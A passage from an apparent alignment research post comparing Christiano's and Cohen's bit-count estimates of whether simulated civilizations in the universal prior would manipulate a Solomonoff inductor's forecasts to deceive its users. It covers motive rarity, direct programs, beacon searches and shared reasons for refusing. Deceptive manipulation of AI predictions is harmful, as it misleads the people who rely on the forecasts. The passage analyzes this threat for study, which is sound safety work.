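
Civilizations that save resources by acting only occasionally reduce the share in the same way. If one civilization in 100 is willing, and each willing one acts with 10% probability, the share is one in 1,000.

Someone who believes in a lead of hundreds of bits, as in Christiano's example about cameras, hardly needs to estimate how probable the motive is. With a lead of 10 bits, the estimate matters a great deal, because the manipulators have 91% of the weight if one civilization in 100 acts and 9% if one in 10,000 does.

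### Cohen's estimates

Cohen compared the manipulators with a direct program rather than the usual intended model. This program would itself look through possible universes, find the data streams that people use for important decisions, and print one of them, with simpler ones more likely to come up. It would get the same advantage that manipulators get from targeting important decisions, but it contains no civilization that steers the output. In an earlier exchange, Christiano had suggested that the intended model might realistically be something like this, though it would have to be very short to compete.

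To match the data from one camera on Earth, each program must also select that camera from all the important data streams. Cohen left this out of the comparison because it takes the same number of bits in both cases.

He gave a point estimate for each remaining item, along with a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after an hour of thinking and writing about it.

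| What has to happen | Range in bits | Estimate in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Civilizations emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| The program hasn't begun its output by then | 10–30 | 18 |
| A civilization makes good guesses about its output channel | 18–150 | 40 |
| It decides to imitate important data streams | 8–35 | 15 |
| It decides to deceive | 1–12 | 5 |
| Total for manipulators | | 96 |
| Direct program, without agents | 18–100 | 30 |

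After Christiano questioned the item about the channel, Cohen lowered it to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60. That reduces the total to 81 bits and puts the manipulators 51 bits behind the direct program instead of 66. The direct program still has about two quadrillion times their weight.

Cohen's result doesn't depend on the motive being rare. The two decisions that make up the motive add 20 bits to the manipulators' total, which corresponds to about one civilization in a million making both. If every civilization made both, the total would fall to 76 bits on the first figures and 61 on the later ones. The manipulators would still be at least 31 bits behind, with less than a billionth of the combined weight.

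It doesn't depend on the difficulty of guessing the channel either, because the first two items alone add up to 36 bits. The most important figure is the 30 bits for the direct program. Cohen didn't know how to write that program, but presumed a fairly simple version existed because the concept is fairly simple.

Suppose the direct program takes 70 bits, well within Cohen's range. On the later figures, civilizations certain to act would beat it by 9 bits, but civilizations with Cohen's one-in-a-million probability of a motive would lose to it by 11. The probability of the motive therefore determines the outcome whenever the direct program takes between 61 and 81 bits. But Cohen described his ranges as fairly correlated, so anyone who raises the figure for the direct program should probably raise the others too.

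The motive could also be much more or less common than one in a million. The low ends of its two ranges add up to 9 bits, or about one civilization in 500, and the high ends add up to 47 bits, or about one in 140 trillion.

The 5 bits for deception are more important than they look. They come from Cohen's guess that nearly all civilizations that shape their output are only trying to survive. Those civilizations have the same advantages as the manipulators, so a short program helps both equally. If the civilizations trying to survive all stay honest, the manipulators remain a small minority no matter how far ahead of the direct program they are.

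### Christiano's objections to the comparison

Christiano called a probability of one in a million "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible", depending on how many resources the project takes. He also didn't see why Cohen had counted two decisions. He argued that a civilization that wants to influence predictors would imitate important data streams in order to deceive someone later, so one decision includes the other. If he is right, the motive might require only about 15 bits, and few of the imitators would be honest.

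His main objection was to the direct program. In 2016 he had argued that a program that refers to the universal prior must describe that prior, and that even a simple interpreter for a programming language takes far more bits than the simplest universes someone can write in it. Cohen answered that civilizations face the same difficulty, because they can become advanced only in universes whose physics allows general computation. Cohen thought universes that settle into simple computations by themselves were at least as common as universes that produce life, but granted that intuitions could reasonably differ.

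Christiano then proposed a fairer comparison, in which the manipulators' program can search many universes just as the direct program can. It could look for a conspicuous pattern that a civilization can make, such as the sequence that appears most often or the data from the highest-energy experiments. He thought such a pattern was very likely easier to describe than a data stream somebody uses for an important prediction.

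A search like this also makes a rare motive much less of a problem. If one civilization in a million builds a beacon, a program that runs a single universe and reads its channel has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a message. A program that instead searches one universe after another until it reaches a beacon will find one, and the extra running time doesn't reduce its weight. Christiano therefore thought such a program could largely avoid Cohen's 15-bit item.

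This works only if the program can tell a beacon from everything else. If nature or civilizations with other aims produce 1,000 similar patterns for every real message, the search loses about 10 bits. Cohen agreed that searching would save a lot, but pointed out that the program must also combine several beacons or choose between them, and translate a physical pattern into bits.

He also thought that looking for beacons was much like looking for important predictors, and tentatively guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He noticed that a narrower category isn't always harder to specify. For example, prime numbers are probably simpler to specify than numbers with fewer than six factors, even though the second group includes every prime.

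A gap of 8 to 15 bits is small enough for the details to matter. Suppose the search for beacons is 12 bits shorter than the direct program, and everyone who builds a beacon means to deceive. The manipulators still have about 80% of the combined weight if there are 1,000 false patterns for each beacon, but only about 4% if there are 100,000.

Manipulators who are behind generally can't make up the difference by choosing fewer targets. If they are 7 bits behind and concentrate on one important data stream in 128, they catch up on that stream but don't influence the other 127. If different civilizations choose different streams, together they can target all 128, but each stream attracts only one civilization in 128, so the manipulators are again 7 bits behind. Christiano agreed that manipulators who were behind would control only a tiny fraction of important predictions unless the contest was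 extremely close.

Christiano understood Cohen to believe that the two sides were close enough for a factor of 1,000 or a billion to matter, and Cohen said this was about right. Christiano considered the contest a "blow-out" in the manipulators' favour.

### Reasons that vary and reasons that bind everyone

Civilizations differ in wealth, values and patience, so some refuse and others act. Suppose one reason for refusing stops 90% of civilizations, a second stops 99% and a third stops half. If the reasons are independent, one civilization in 2,000 still acts, which reduces the lead by about 11 bits. If they mostly stop the same civilizations, the reduction may be only 6.6 bits.

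Cohen objected to this way of counting. He thought Christiano's story repeatedly has civilizations do something unreasonable and then accounts for it by adding a few bits, so that by the end, their pursuit of their own goals explains little of what they do.

If acting is unreasonable, the reason against it may apply to every civilization that understands it. The reason could be a proof that the project can't change any forecast, or a decisive argument that wanting to change one is a mistake. If every civilization held back for that reason, the manipulators would have no weight, however large their lead would otherwise be.

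Suppose the manipulators have a 10-bit lead. If half of all civilizations refuse to manipulate, the lead shrinks by one bit, and the manipulators still have 99.8% of the weight. But if there is a 50% chance that every civilization refuses for the same reason, there is a 50% chance that the forecast is free of manipulation. Doubt about whether such a shared reason exists therefore can't be treated as a one-bit reduction in the lead.

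Christiano's one chance in 1,000 could be the fraction of civilizations that act, or the probability that all of them act rather than none. In the first case, manipulators with a 10-bit lead have about half of the weight. In the second, their expected share is only 0.1%. An estimate of what our own civilization might do doesn't show which reading is right.

Nostalgebraist's objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* might apply to every civilization, because no amount of intelligence or wealth makes the prior computable. But uncomputability rules out only exact calculation. Some civilizations can approximate an inductor's behaviour better than others, so the remaining difficulty varies between them.

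Another candidate is the suspicion in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that caring about the whole mathematical multiverse is a philosophical mistake. This would stop everyone only if every capable civilization discovered the mistake and changed its values. Some might accept the argument and keep the preference anyway.

Wei Dai's estimate with a trillion simulations, which Wyeth quotes, can still hold if civilizations' reasons vary, because that many simulations make up for many refusals. But it fails if no civilization is willing, since there would then be no simulations.

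Even if every civilization had a sound reason not to manipulate inductors, some might do it by mistake. If one in 10 million did, the manipulators would lose about 23 bits, and a large lead could make up for that. But those civilizations would have to be wrong about whether to act and still be right about physics, the inductor's data and their own output channel. If civilizations that misjudge one of these usually misjudge the others too, successful manipulators would be much rarer than one in 10 million.

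Christiano's main remaining doubt is whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to influence an inductor. The answer may depend on the kind of inductor. If an inductor's estimate doesn't depend on any civilization's decision, its link strength is zero for all of them, so they all have the same reason to leave it alone. They might still want to influence another inductor that reasons for longer.

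### Whether one willing universe is enough

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes the argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim". The argument needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence ours, and that universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

How many extra bits it takes to reach a willing universe depends on how rare the motive is. Suppose there is one inhabited universe at the shortest program length, two at one bit longer, four at two bits longer, and so on. If one in a million has willing inhabitants, a search in order of length will typically find the first about 19 bits past the shortest, which is close to the 20 bits in the table. If the number of inhabited universes grows by only half with each extra bit, the first will typically be about 31 bits past the shortest.

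Xu thinks there is plenty of room for those extra bits. Specifying a universe with life takes very little of the million bytes that an inductor may have observed, and Xu suggests that the rest can be used to specify properties that make its inhabitants likelier to want to influence this particular decision. A one-in-a-million motive would take about twenty bits, which is less than three bytes, so it would easily fit.

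A short program can print a long record, so a million bytes of observations don't require a million-byte program. If the manipulators' program has a 10-bit lead over the shortest program that predicts without manipulation, adding 10 bits, little more than one byte, uses up that lead.

Those extra bits could select physics or a starting pattern that tends to produce the right values, such as a universe that fills up early and leaves its inhabitants little to do there. Writing the desire directly into the program would probably take many more bits. Cohen argued that the instructions would have to override the inhabitants' reasons for not acting or specify the whole behaviour from scratch.

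Xu's remark is closest to right for a program that searches for beacons. It can skip every uninterested civilization, so one willing civilization within its reach may be enough. If a universal reason stops everyone who understands it from building beacons, the search would continue until it reached a civilization that had built one by mistake.
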